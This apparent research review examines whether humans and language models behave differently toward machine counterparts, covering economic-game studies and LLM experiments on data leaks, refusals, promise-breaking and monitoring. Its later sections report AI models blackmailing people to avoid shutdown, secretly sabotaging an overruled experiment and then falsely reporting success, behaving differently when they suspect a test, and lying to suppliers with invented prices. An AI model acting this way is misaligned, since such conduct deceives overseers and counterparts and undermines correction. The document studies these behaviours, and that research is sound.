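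The prisoner's dilemma also provides evidence for habit. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), people who knew their opponent was a computer cooperated about 60 percent of the time, compared with an average of 47 percent in a meta-analysis of 130 single-round experiments. These figures come from different people playing under different conditions, so we don't know how much the same group would have cooperated with human opponents.

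People may also cooperate less with a computer for purely strategic reasons. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* (2018), participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperated more with a person than with a computer. Some said in interviews that they thought they could influence the person's later choices but not the computer's. Even a completely selfish player who believed this would have reason to cooperate only with the person.

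The same could be true in Arizona, where the human groups stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish student might have contributed to encourage the others. But she would have had no reason to do so in the last round, when the difference between playing with people and playing with computers was 37 points. Strategy therefore can't explain that difference, unless the students were also confused about strategy.

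### Who gets the computer's earnings

A participant who gives money to a program may assume that a person will receive it. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments with machine players and found that 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment whose machine conditions differed only in this information.

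In the experiment, 899 people each made 30 choices between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and the other more generous. Some played a dictator game, in which the other player does nothing. The rest chose after the other player had made a first move. The program imitated human first moves.

| Other player | Who received its earnings | How often people shared | Earlier experiments with this rule |
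|---|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% | Not applicable |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% | 7 |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% | 2 |
| Machine | Not mentioned | 14.5% | 132 |
| Machine | The machine "earned" them | 13.4% | 14 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | 5 |

People shared 20.6 points less often in the last row, with a machine, than in the first, but most of this difference depends on the beneficiary. When a machine stood between the participant and another person who got the money, sharing fell by only 5.6 points. Removing that person while keeping the machine lowered it by a further 15 points. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows could not separate these two effects, and might conclude that people care less about machines.

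The estimated value that people placed on the other player's earnings followed the same pattern. Participants who were ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise a human player's earnings by £1, about £0.31 if a machine collected the money for someone, and almost nothing if nobody received it. Altruism and guilt toward a beneficiary can therefore persist when a machine plays in that person's place, although they seem to weaken.

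People shared two and a half times as often when they read that the programmer would receive the machine's earnings as when they read that nobody would, although the money presumably ended up in the research budget either way. The programmer was one of the experimenters and kept the earnings for that budget.

Confusion seems to be a smaller problem in this kind of choice than in public goods games. When the generous option did not increase the two players' combined earnings, only 3 to 5 percent of participants chose it for a machine without a beneficiary. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute these choices to confusion or concern about the experimenter's opinion.

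Participants who read nothing about the machine's earnings had to guess who received them. When asked after playing, 41.9 percent said that nobody did and 3.8 percent said that the experimenter kept the money. Among 150 other people who read the same instructions but made no choices, the figures were 18.2 and 21.4 percent. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people believe what makes their selfishness easier to justify. But the participants answered after choosing, so some may have been making excuses to the researchers instead of reporting what they had believed while they played. Either way, an experimenter who leaves out the payment rule can't tell whether participants cared little about a machine or assumed that nobody received its earnings.

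### Partners with an AI label

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people cooperate less with AI because they expect it to be selfish. Their clearest test was a trust game with 403 participants. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Second players knew the first player had trusted them. Seventy-five percent of those facing a person chose 70 points each, compared with 34 percent of those facing an AI agent.

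Expectations can't explain this gap, because before the first player moved, 79 percent of second players expected a person to cooperate and 83 percent expected the AI to. People also cooperated less with AI in a prisoner's dilemma (36 percent, against 49 percent with people) and in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players (56 against 69 percent). In Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner lowers one's own earnings, the difference (80 against 86 percent) was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to exploit AI for money and not simply to beat it.

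Taking 100 points instead of 70 earned the second player another 60 cents and cost a human partner $1.40. If the partner is an AI, the harm depends on who, if anyone, receives its points. A second player who thought nobody received them could take the 100 without caring less about anyone. The pattern also varies by culture, according to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), so the partner's lack of feelings alone can't explain it.

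An AI partner may also play differently from a person. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, ruled this out by having people play every role. They placed participants in groups of three and labelled some of them as AI to their opponents, without telling anyone their own label. The 2,234 participants in the final sample bargained for ten rounds over 12 points that lost value with time. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third.

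In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned £0.725 a round on average and players labeled as human earned £0.879, so the AI label reduced their earnings by about 18 percent. Groups left AI-labeled players out of agreements somewhat more often, but about 71 percent of the gap came from worse terms when they were included.

Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI was an independent agent and others that it was acting for a person who had delegated decisions to it. The gap was £0.160 under the first description and £0.148 under the second. A test of whether the descriptions had practically the same effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the AI could still benefit modestly from representing a person.

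This looks different from the large effect of a beneficiary that von Schenk and colleagues found. One reason may be that a bargainer has to guess what the other player will accept. If she thinks an AI will settle for less, she'll offer it less even if it acts on a person's behalf. Another may be that the descriptions were about who made the decisions, whereas von Schenk and colleagues told participants who would get the money.

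### When participants doubt the partner

Houser and Kurzban suggest that one possible reason participants give to computers is that they don't believe the instructions. The Lausanne researchers reply that this objection applies equally to the condition with human players, since participants told they are playing with people may suspect they are playing with a program.

Some experiments give participants good reason to doubt that a supposedly human opponent is real. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, described as a person, a rule-based program and a language model. The language model GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The descriptions affected most measures of cooperation, but 50 rounds gave participants plenty of chances to notice something odd about the "person".

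Disbelief in either direction makes the two conditions more alike. Suppose a share *p* of participants in the human condition think they face a computer, a share *q* in the computer condition think they face people, and everyone acts on what she believes. Then

measured difference = (1 − *p* − *q*) × difference between people who believe they face a person and people who believe they face a computer.

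In the Arizona experiment, the measured difference was 24.2 points. As an invented example, if *p* had been 20 percent and *q* 10 percent, the difference due to belief would have been 24.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 34.6 points. Students who believed they were playing with people would have contributed 59.7 percent, and those who believed they were playing with computers 25.1 percent. Confusion would then account for 42 percent of contributions instead of 54, so even modest disbelief can noticeably change the result.

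Experimenters try to prevent suspicion or measure it. The Lausanne laboratory forbids deception and tells participants so. According to *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, reviewers have disagreed about how much such a policy matters. Bonetti concluded in 1998 that deception barely affects behaviour, while Ortmann and Hertwig concluded in 2002 that people who have experienced it become more suspicious and behave differently.

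Godazgar and colleagues excluded players who couldn't identify their opponents' labels after the game. The remaining players had noticed the labels but might not have believed them, so the researchers also asked whether players had doubted that the "AI" opponents were AI. Of 2,227 players, 204 (9.2 percent) said yes. By design, about a quarter of players saw no AI label on either opponent. If none of them reported a doubt, the share among the rest was about 12 percent.

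Asking participants at the end whether they suspected the other player was a computer can itself make them suspicious. Their answers also don't show when a doubt arose or how strong it was. It would be more informative to ask them during the game how likely the other player is to be a person, much as the Diplomacy players guessed which opponents were human.

Removing everyone who reports a doubt can introduce a new error. If selfish people more readily persuade themselves that no one is there, excluding doubters leaves fewer selfish people in the human condition and makes its participants look more generous. Reporting the results both with and without the doubters is safer.

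### Three things to control

An experimenter can interpret a difference between a human and a computer condition only if she controls the counterpart, the beneficiary and the participant's belief separately. To isolate the counterpart, she can have either a person or a program play the other role while the same third person receives that role's earnings. To isolate the beneficiary, she can keep the program and pay its earnings either to a person or to nobody. In both comparisons, she has to state the payment rule and measure whether participants believe the rule and what they have read about the other player.

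Von Schenk and colleagues made the second comparison but only approximated the first, because their human player kept her own earnings while the machine's earnings went to someone else. The drop of 5.6 points when a machine played for someone else may therefore partly reflect the change in who received the earnings. They also did not include a human player whose earnings went to nobody, so they could not test whether people still treat a person more generously than a program when neither has anything to gain.

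## Language models told that a bot, a pipeline or nobody receives the message

An experimenter can change a language model's counterpart by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. Suppose a model answers questions for a hotel. It has instructions to fill as many rooms as possible and a notice that the pool is closed. In one version of the prompt, a guest asks whether the pool is open. In another, a travel company's booking bot asks for a guest. The question could also come from an automated pipeline, a chain of programs that pass data to one another, or the prompt could state that nobody will read the answer. The experimenter would count how often the model answers that the pool is open in each version. She would also use a neutral question, as the MASK researchers did, to check that the model takes the pool to be closed.

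Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only who or what a language model is told will receive its message, and counts the model's false statements. Researchers have changed the counterpart and counted leaks of personal data, refusals and changes of opinion. They have also counted broken promises among language models, but without a matching condition in which the other players are people.

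### Leaking personal data to an agent

The closest test concerns privacy. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave four language models an invented file of personal data, such as diagnoses and account numbers, along with a policy for handling it and a request for its contents. One sentence told the model whether its reply would go to a person using a secure portal or to an automated AI agent in a pipeline. The study also varied whether the model replied in ordinary text or in JSON, a structured format that programs can easily read. A reply counted as a leak if it revealed data from the file that the model had no permission to disclose.

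The table shows the percentage of replies that leaked something, out of 3,464 replies in 222 scenarios.

| Model | Text to a person | Text to an agent | JSON to a person | JSON to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 95.5% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | 96.4% | 80.2% | 90.5% |
| Mistral Large | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
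| All four | 83.3% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

In ordinary text, every model leaked more often to the agent, by 11.5 percentage points overall. In JSON, the overall difference almost disappeared, but only because opposite differences in individual models offset each other. Claude leaked about 10 points more often to the agent, and Llama about 10 points less often.

The leak rates are high because El Yagoubi and colleagues used scenarios designed to draw out private data. With ordinary requests, models leaked in 12 percent of cases. In the designed scenarios, models leaked legal and corporate data to people more than 96 percent of the time, which left little room for a higher rate with agents. For health data, the rate rose from 59 percent with people to 83 percent with agents. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

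A prompt that mentions an AI agent in a pipeline also suggests a technical setting, where passing on complete data is routine. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the AI recipient, El Yagoubi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a third recipient, a human software engineer working on a data workflow. In 100 scenarios, the model leaked an average of 4.2 items to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Three-quarters of the increase between the user and the agent therefore also occurred with the human engineer.

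The difference between the engineer and the agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.259). The difference between the engineer and the ordinary user could also be due to chance, after correcting for the three comparisons the researchers made. Only the difference between the user and the agent is reasonably well supported. A similar follow-up with Llama found no significant effect, even though Llama had shown the largest gap in the main experiment. The hotel experiment would need the same kind of control, such as a human employee of the travel company who enters guests' questions into a booking system.

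El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that training may explain the gap. Models learn caution about private data mostly from conversations with people, so they may connect that caution with human readers. In a small pilot on another Llama model, the researchers switched off one of the components that were more active when the reader was human, and the model leaked a social security number to a person. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learned not to lie in conversations with people might also not apply that lesson when it writes to a pipeline.

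But leaking information to an agent isn't the same as lying to it, since an agent that receives a full medical record learns more of the truth than a person who receives a redacted one. The patient loses privacy whether the record leaks to an agent or a person, so the patient can't be the reason the model is less careful with an agent.

The same kind of test could still provide evidence about honesty. A model protecting a patient's privacy might refuse openly, or it might falsely claim to have no record of him. Researchers could count these false claims, but they would have to compare only replies that withheld the data. Otherwise, a model that withholds data from people more often might appear to lie to them more simply because it has more occasions to give an excuse.

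El Yagoubi and colleagues found a larger gap with an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which 68.8 percent of messages between agents leaked data, compared with 27.2 percent of messages to people. However, AgentLeak measured whole systems, in which messages to agents also differed in format and purpose, so these figures don't show how much the recipient's identity mattered.

### Refusing an agent's request

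Models can also become less accommodating when their counterpart is a machine. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as a user seeking a promotion that would displace the person above her. The researchers presented each request once as coming from a person and once as coming from an AI agent, changing as little else as possible. They did the same with control requests that shift nobody's power but that models often refuse for other reasons, such as writing a one-sided argument on a divisive issue.

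| What the requester wants | Odds of refusing an agent, relative to a person |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 2.01 |
| To reduce another party's power | 2.24 |
| To take power from another party | 2.13 |
| Help that shifts nobody's power (control) | 1.43 |

If a model has a 25 percent chance of refusing a person's request, doubling the odds of refusal from 1:3 to 2:3 raises that chance to 40 percent. When a model's decision on a power-shifting request changed, it changed toward refusing the agent in 71 to 76 percent of cases and the other way in the rest.

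Martorell and colleagues cite El Yagoubi's privacy experiment as evidence that models treat AI agents differently, but the difference there was in the opposite direction. Models shared more with agents in the privacy experiment, whereas they helped agents less in *PowerBench*. The results are compatible because the agents had different roles. In the privacy experiment, the agent was a step in a pipeline and requested nothing for itself. In *PowerBench*, it asked for power, and a model may treat an AI gaining power as worse than a person gaining it. The larger gap on power-shifting requests supports this explanation, but the gap on the control requests suggests that models are also somewhat more reluctant to help agents in general.

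In the hotel experiment, a model could also infer the purpose of the question from a label such as "booking bot". It might give the bot an evasive or false answer because it infers that the bot is collecting data for a competitor, not because it applies a lower standard of honesty to machines.

Martorell and colleagues recorded whether the reply contained useful help, not whether it was true, and a refusal is not a false statement. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They point out that because models refuse humans less often, AI agents could have an incentive to pose as humans, which is a different honesty problem.

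### Deferring to a user or another AI

A model may also tell its counterpart what the counterpart already believes. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested how eight models revise their views on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first rated the options on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented the dilemma again with a different rating, which they attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed to the new rating if it gave that rating a higher probability than its original rating.

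The models were generally more influenced by a view presented as their own earlier judgment. A model that answers differently depending on who is said to hold the same view is responding to the source. But it may have changed its assessment, which isn't dishonest. Endorsing the user's rating while still holding a different one would be dishonest, but the ratings alone can't show whether the model did this. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answer that would make a reply false.

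Results on moral questions may not carry over to facts. Wang and Koch also found that models moved readily toward a moral view close to their own and much less toward a distant one. When they repeated this with simple factual questions, the pattern mostly disappeared, and one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move toward the planted answers at all. A model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma under pressure from a user might therefore keep its answer about whether the pool is open.

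Changing a label in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model accepts it. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation. Its researchers trained models on sets of claims and then, in some tests, told them they had just learned something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. The study doesn't measure truthfulness, but experimenters could use a similar challenge to find out whether a model believes its counterpart is a bot or is only going along with the prompt.

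### Promises assigned to a model

Studies of promises come closer to measuring lies. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) put nine models into six single-round games. In one, each player has 5 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. With three players, someone who promises to contribute 5 tokens but keeps them all ends up with 2.5 more than if they had kept the promise, and each of the others ends up with 2.5 fewer.

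Each model received a prompt containing its own public announcement and those of the other agents, then made its actual choice. On average, the choice contradicted the model's announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

These figures don't necessarily show widespread lying, because the models did not make the announcements themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned them, working through every possible combination. If each announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored its announcement would contradict it by chance half the time in the three games with two choices, and five times out of six in the three games with six choices. If each game also counted equally, the model would break two-thirds of its "promises" overall.

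GPT-5-mini broke 66.7 percent at every group size, exactly the rate this calculation predicts. The average of 56.6 percent is lower, which suggests that announcements had some influence on most models. But an announcement in the prompt may not look much like a promise, and the instructions told the models to maximize their payout.

The models' reasoning also suggests that they often ignored the announcements. Shi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, rate 20,428 cases of promise-breaking by how much awareness the reasoning showed. The lowest score meant that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and the highest scores required words such as "lie" or some strategic thinking about being unobserved. For most models, most cases scored low. A model may take something into account without writing it down, so a low score does not prove that it was unaware.

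The models did seem sensitive to whether breaking a promise would harm the group. They broke promises 72.9 percent of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group as a whole, but 38.4 percent of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense. Similarly, Gneezy's senders lied less often when a lie cost the receiver more. However, the models mostly faced these two situations in different games, so the rules of those games may explain part of the gap.

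### Promises that models make themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

This procedure can show whether a model planned to break its word. For example, a breach was planned if the model privately planned to order an expensive meal, announced that it would order a cheap one, and then ordered the expensive one. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were planned. But in a game where at least one player has to volunteer to accept a loss, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its breaches. The models wrote these plans on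 request, so the plans may not reflect what led to their choices.

Each model's honesty varied greatly between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in the volunteering game. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2 and 98.6 percent, depending on the game. If an experimenter tested a model with a bot in one game and a person in another, a large difference in honesty could therefore be due entirely to the games.

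Models can break most of their announcements without exploiting one another. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. Each diner comes out 3 ahead if all order the cheap dish and 2 ahead if all order the expensive one, but a diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish comes out 6.8 ahead and leaves the others with 1.8 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 models contradicted 96.7 percent of their announcements in this game, ordered expensive dishes and earned 2 each. Groups of Llama models contradicted 98.4 percent, but they did no harm because they announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones, and they earned 2.99 each.

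Experience sometimes made announcements more truthful without making models more generous. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the restaurant game together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, although their earnings had not changed. Honesty can therefore change while cooperation doesn't, which is another reason why experiments on cooperation with bots can't replace experiments on lying to them.

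Models may also interpret announcements differently. Llama tended to act as if other players' announcements were commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as non-binding. In the restaurant game, one Llama model playing with four Claude models earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude model. A custom among players that announcements mean little would explain the behaviour of Claude and GPT-5.2, much as the customs of poker explain Phil Hellmuth's lie.

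Language-model agents lie more when they are explicitly permitted to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about sustainability declared what they would do next, including whom they would attack. Their declarations were dishonest 44 percent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 percent of the time when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked. If one line permitting lies can have this effect, a label such as "bot" could also increase lying by suggesting that the usual rules don't apply.

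### Why a human arm is necessary

These promise-breaking rates don't show whether models are less honest with machines than with people, because they cover only promises to agents. A model that breaks 57 percent of its promises to agents might break the same share of its promises to people, or a smaller or larger one.

Experiments on human participants can't supply the missing figure. If Vanberg's participants kept their promises more often than language models do, that would show a difference between humans and models, but it wouldn't show how either treats different counterparts. His participants also made their own promises and played for real money, and nobody told them to maximize their earnings.

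The prompts in the two studies by Shi and colleagues don't state whether the other players are people or machines. They call them "agents", "players", "diners" or "fishermen", and economists use "agent" for people as well as programs. The models may therefore not have treated the other players as machines, and the rates describe how models behaved toward players of an unspecified kind.

Related studies have similar gaps. Taylor and Bergen leave human recipients to future work, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which some players have secret roles and must mislead the rest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) does involve people. It places language-model agents in markets where buyers can't judge what they need, as with many car repairs, and also runs simulations with only AI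 participants.

But real people and real programs also behave differently, so a cleaner test would give the model identical messages and change only the description of who sent them. A version of the restaurant game could describe the other four diners as people, programs that represent people, programs that represent nobody, or a fixed set of orders with no diners behind them. In every version, the model would write its own announcement and the researchers would script the others.

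The version with fixed orders would show whether a model keeps its word when it has no counterpart. If it broke about half of its announcements both in that version and with people, its promises would seem to have little influence on its behavior, whether or not anyone receives them. If it kept nearly all of them in both versions, that would look more like an aversion to lying itself.

### No reader and no overseer

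A prompt stating that nobody will see the answer removes both the reader, who might believe the answer and act on it, and the overseer, who might notice a false answer and correct or punish the model. Either can be present without the other, as in these versions of the hotel's message.

| | Someone may check the exchange | Nobody checks the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **A guest reads the answer** | The hotel keeps a log and reviews it | The hotel keeps no log |
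| **No guest reads the answer** | An engineer reviews a sample of test answers | A program deletes the answer at once |

Participants in private report tasks were usually in the lower left position, with the experimenter as their only overseer. A speaker who fears suspicion is responding to an overseer, while one who worries about misleading someone is responding to a reader or to a beneficiary who depends on what the reader does.

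To test whether models misbehave, researchers have often told them that nobody is monitoring them, but this mostly changes who could catch the model, not who relies on its words. If a prompt removes both the readers and the monitoring and the model lies more, we can't tell which change mattered. The model may have learned to be honest because false answers mislead people, or because raters gave false answers low scores during training. If a model answering hotel guests is told that the hotel no longer keeps logs, only the second kind of honesty should weaken, because guests still read the answers.

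Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether models mention a hint more often when told they are being monitored. He gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a tag marking that answer as verified. Some prompts also stated that researchers were monitoring and logging the model's reasoning. Models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of cases without this notice and 21.8 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

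The notice mentioned an overseer and also asked for honesty, by telling the model to make sure that its reasoning was accurate, but it had almost no effect on average. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 4 mentioned hints in 7 percent of cases without the notice and 15 percent with it, while GPT-5.2 fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

Mehta also tried stronger wording, such as a warning that hidden influences would be flagged. The disclosure rate was 33.2 percent under a plain notice and 39.5 percent with all the stronger phrases combined. With about 220 trials for each wording, that difference could easily arise by chance.

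Leaving out a hint is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model that ignored the hint and worked out the right answer had no particular reason to mention it. Mehta argues that models leave hints out deliberately, since they confirmed having noticed one in 99.4 percent of replies to a later question. But he acknowledges that asking about hints may prompt models to claim they saw them. When he instructed models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported finding one 68.2 percent of the time. His software also searched for words as ordinary as "notice" and "observe", so it may have counted some replies as disclosures when they did not disclose anything.

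Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, varied what language model agents were told about who was monitoring them. Four GPT-5.2 agents debated whether artificial intelligence is conscious, in 100 sessions divided among five versions of the prompt. In some sessions, the agents were told that human researchers were monitoring the debate, and in others that an automated system was monitoring it with no humans present. In another version, they were told that their audience was university researchers but that nobody was monitoring or evaluating them.

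Word variety rose between the first and last rounds by about 24 to 25 percent in the two main monitoring conditions, 22.2 percent with the automated system and 17.7 percent with an audience but no monitoring. The five conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.031), but that doesn't establish that the small gap between human and automated monitoring is real. Agents with an audience also wrote longer messages, which may explain part of their lower variety, since longer texts tend to repeat more words.

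Word variety has no direct connection with honesty, since a model can state a falsehood in rich or plain language. The topic also has no settled answer, so the agents' claims can't be checked against one. The design is still useful because it separates an audience from an overseer. An experiment on lying could use the same prompts but ask a question with a known answer, such as whether the pool is open, and add a version in which an overseer checks the answers but no guest reads them.

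### Developers' rules

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and training on such rules could affect how a model treats a machine. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated 22 January 2026, for the principle that models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's Model Spec for the principle that models should not erode civic participation. These principles limit what a model should help someone do, so a model could follow both and still tell the booking bot that the pool is open.

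How far an honesty rule covers messages to machines depends on what the rule forbids. A rule against stating anything the model believes false applies equally whether the message goes to a guest, a bot, a pipeline or nobody, much like pure lie aversion. A rule against misleading people covers the booking bot only because a guest will rely on the bot's information. It also covers a pipeline whose output eventually reaches someone, but not an answer that a program deletes unread.

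A rule that protects "the user" is ambiguous when one program messages another, because the user could be the program, the company that runs it or the guest it represents. A model also often can't determine whether a live person is present, and a developer could instruct it to assume that one is unless it has clear evidence otherwise. A model that followed this instruction would behave the same way after a vague mention of automation as it does with a human guest, so an experimenter would have to state explicitly that no person is present before expecting any difference.

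## Language models that conclude their counterpart is simulated

A language model may conclude that its counterpart is not real even when its instructions describe a customer or a colleague. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while running a simulated vending machine business, wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The customers were simulated, but in July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to deceive real people while describing them as simulated.

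### Two kinds of awareness

A model shows simulation awareness when it states or considers that its environment or counterparts are not real, and evaluation awareness when it states or considers that someone is testing its conduct. It can show one without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may take every computer and email address to be artificial without suspecting that researchers are checking how well it behaves. While answering a real hotel guest, it may suspect that someone will grade the conversation.

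Simulation awareness and evaluation awareness can have opposite effects on honesty. Lying to a simulated guest harms no real guest, so simulation awareness removes one reason to be honest. Evaluation awareness adds a reason if the model has learned in training that examiners penalize lies. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that the two also bias tests in opposite directions. A test overestimates how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real, and underestimates it if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test.

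The formula for human speakers shows how the two might combine, if its costs are replaced by penalties that represent how strongly training discourages each thing. Suppose the penalty for any lie is 0.80, plus 1.00 if it harms a real person and 0.50 if an examiner sees it. If the guest is certainly real and nobody is checking, the total penalty is 1.80. If the model thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the guest is simulated, the expected penalty for harm falls to 0.10 and the total to 0.90. If it is also certain that an examiner is reading, the total is 1.40. Raising the examiner penalty from 0.50 to 1.50 brings the total to 2.40, which is higher than for the lie to the real guest. Concluding that a guest is simulated can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on whether it also concludes that someone is checking.

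### Blackmail and sabotage in invented workplaces

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", language models worked in fictional companies, and some could blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so far more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that the scenario was a test. If only concern for the victim had held it back, we would expect the opposite, because blackmailing an invented person hurts nobody. It seems more likely that the model was more careful when it thought it was being tested.

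However, the researchers didn't decide which runs would contain which statement. A model inclined to refuse may examine the scenario longer and notice more signs that it was made up, while a model that has settled on blackmail may have no reason to ask whether the scenario is real. To find out whether the conclusion changes the conduct, researchers would have to pick half of the runs at random, add evidence to those runs that the scenario is real, and compare all the runs in each half, whatever the model concluded.

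Later work doesn't clearly repeat the pattern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour, and looks for other failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and had objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's capacity for introspection, but the project lead overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly swapped a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then told its simulated colleagues that everything had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions.

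Gemini carried out secret sabotage of this kind in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of the 20. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs (58 percent) and in 4 of the other 8 (50 percent). Twenty runs are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

A comparison between models suggests the opposite of the blackmail result. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected an evaluation more often than any other model and also deceived its colleagues most often. Models from other companies voiced the suspicion in at most two of 20 runs each, and only one of them, Kimi K2.6, intervened secretly, in a single run. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini's suspicion and its sabotage both came from recognizing the scenario as a test. They also developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, including Gemini, and looking for interesting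 failures, so the other models may not have been tested on a version that would have led them to intervene secretly.

### How plausible models find honesty tests

The MASK benchmark, which counts a model as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, also relies on invented scenarios. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed MASK's instructions to several Google models and asked whether they were likely to receive such instructions in real use. They asked the same about instructions written by real software developers. Every model except Gemma 3 rated most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than the developers' instructions, and larger, newer models generally gave the MASK scenarios the lowest ratings.

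Asking whether something is realistic can itself raise doubts, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the less leading question of what job each prompt's writer most probably had. It often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for the real instructions. Even this question prompts the model to infer who the writer is, which it may never do when it is only answering a MASK prompt.

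Some replies suggest that models treat a scenario as fiction without any such question. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice to the dialogue. MASK's method would label this a lie, though the reply reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues told models that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always dropped the character.

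A scenario can be so implausible that the model only performs in it, but a more believable one can change the belief that researchers want to compare with the model's statement. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say anything else. Models judged these prompts far more plausible than MASK's. The researchers think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed itself to be, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

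A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results of experiments that name the counterpart in the prompt. A line stating that nobody will read the answer might seem odd enough to raise that suspicion, while a line about a hotel guest would not. A difference in lying between the two versions could then come from the suspicion rather than the missing reader. Researchers could check this by asking the model to rate how plausible each version is. They should ask in separate conversations so that the question doesn't affect the answers they are comparing.

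### Lies in a simulated business

Vending-Bench comes from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs. A model receives $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. TechFeed reports that only the final bank balance counts. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is an average of five runs, and the current version includes suppliers who act against the model's interests. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run rival machines and can email one another, trade and send money. The model's instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximize its balance.

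Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month and used no other supplier, although it had ordered from competitors. The claim helped it obtain a 40 percent discount. The model also quoted competitors' prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

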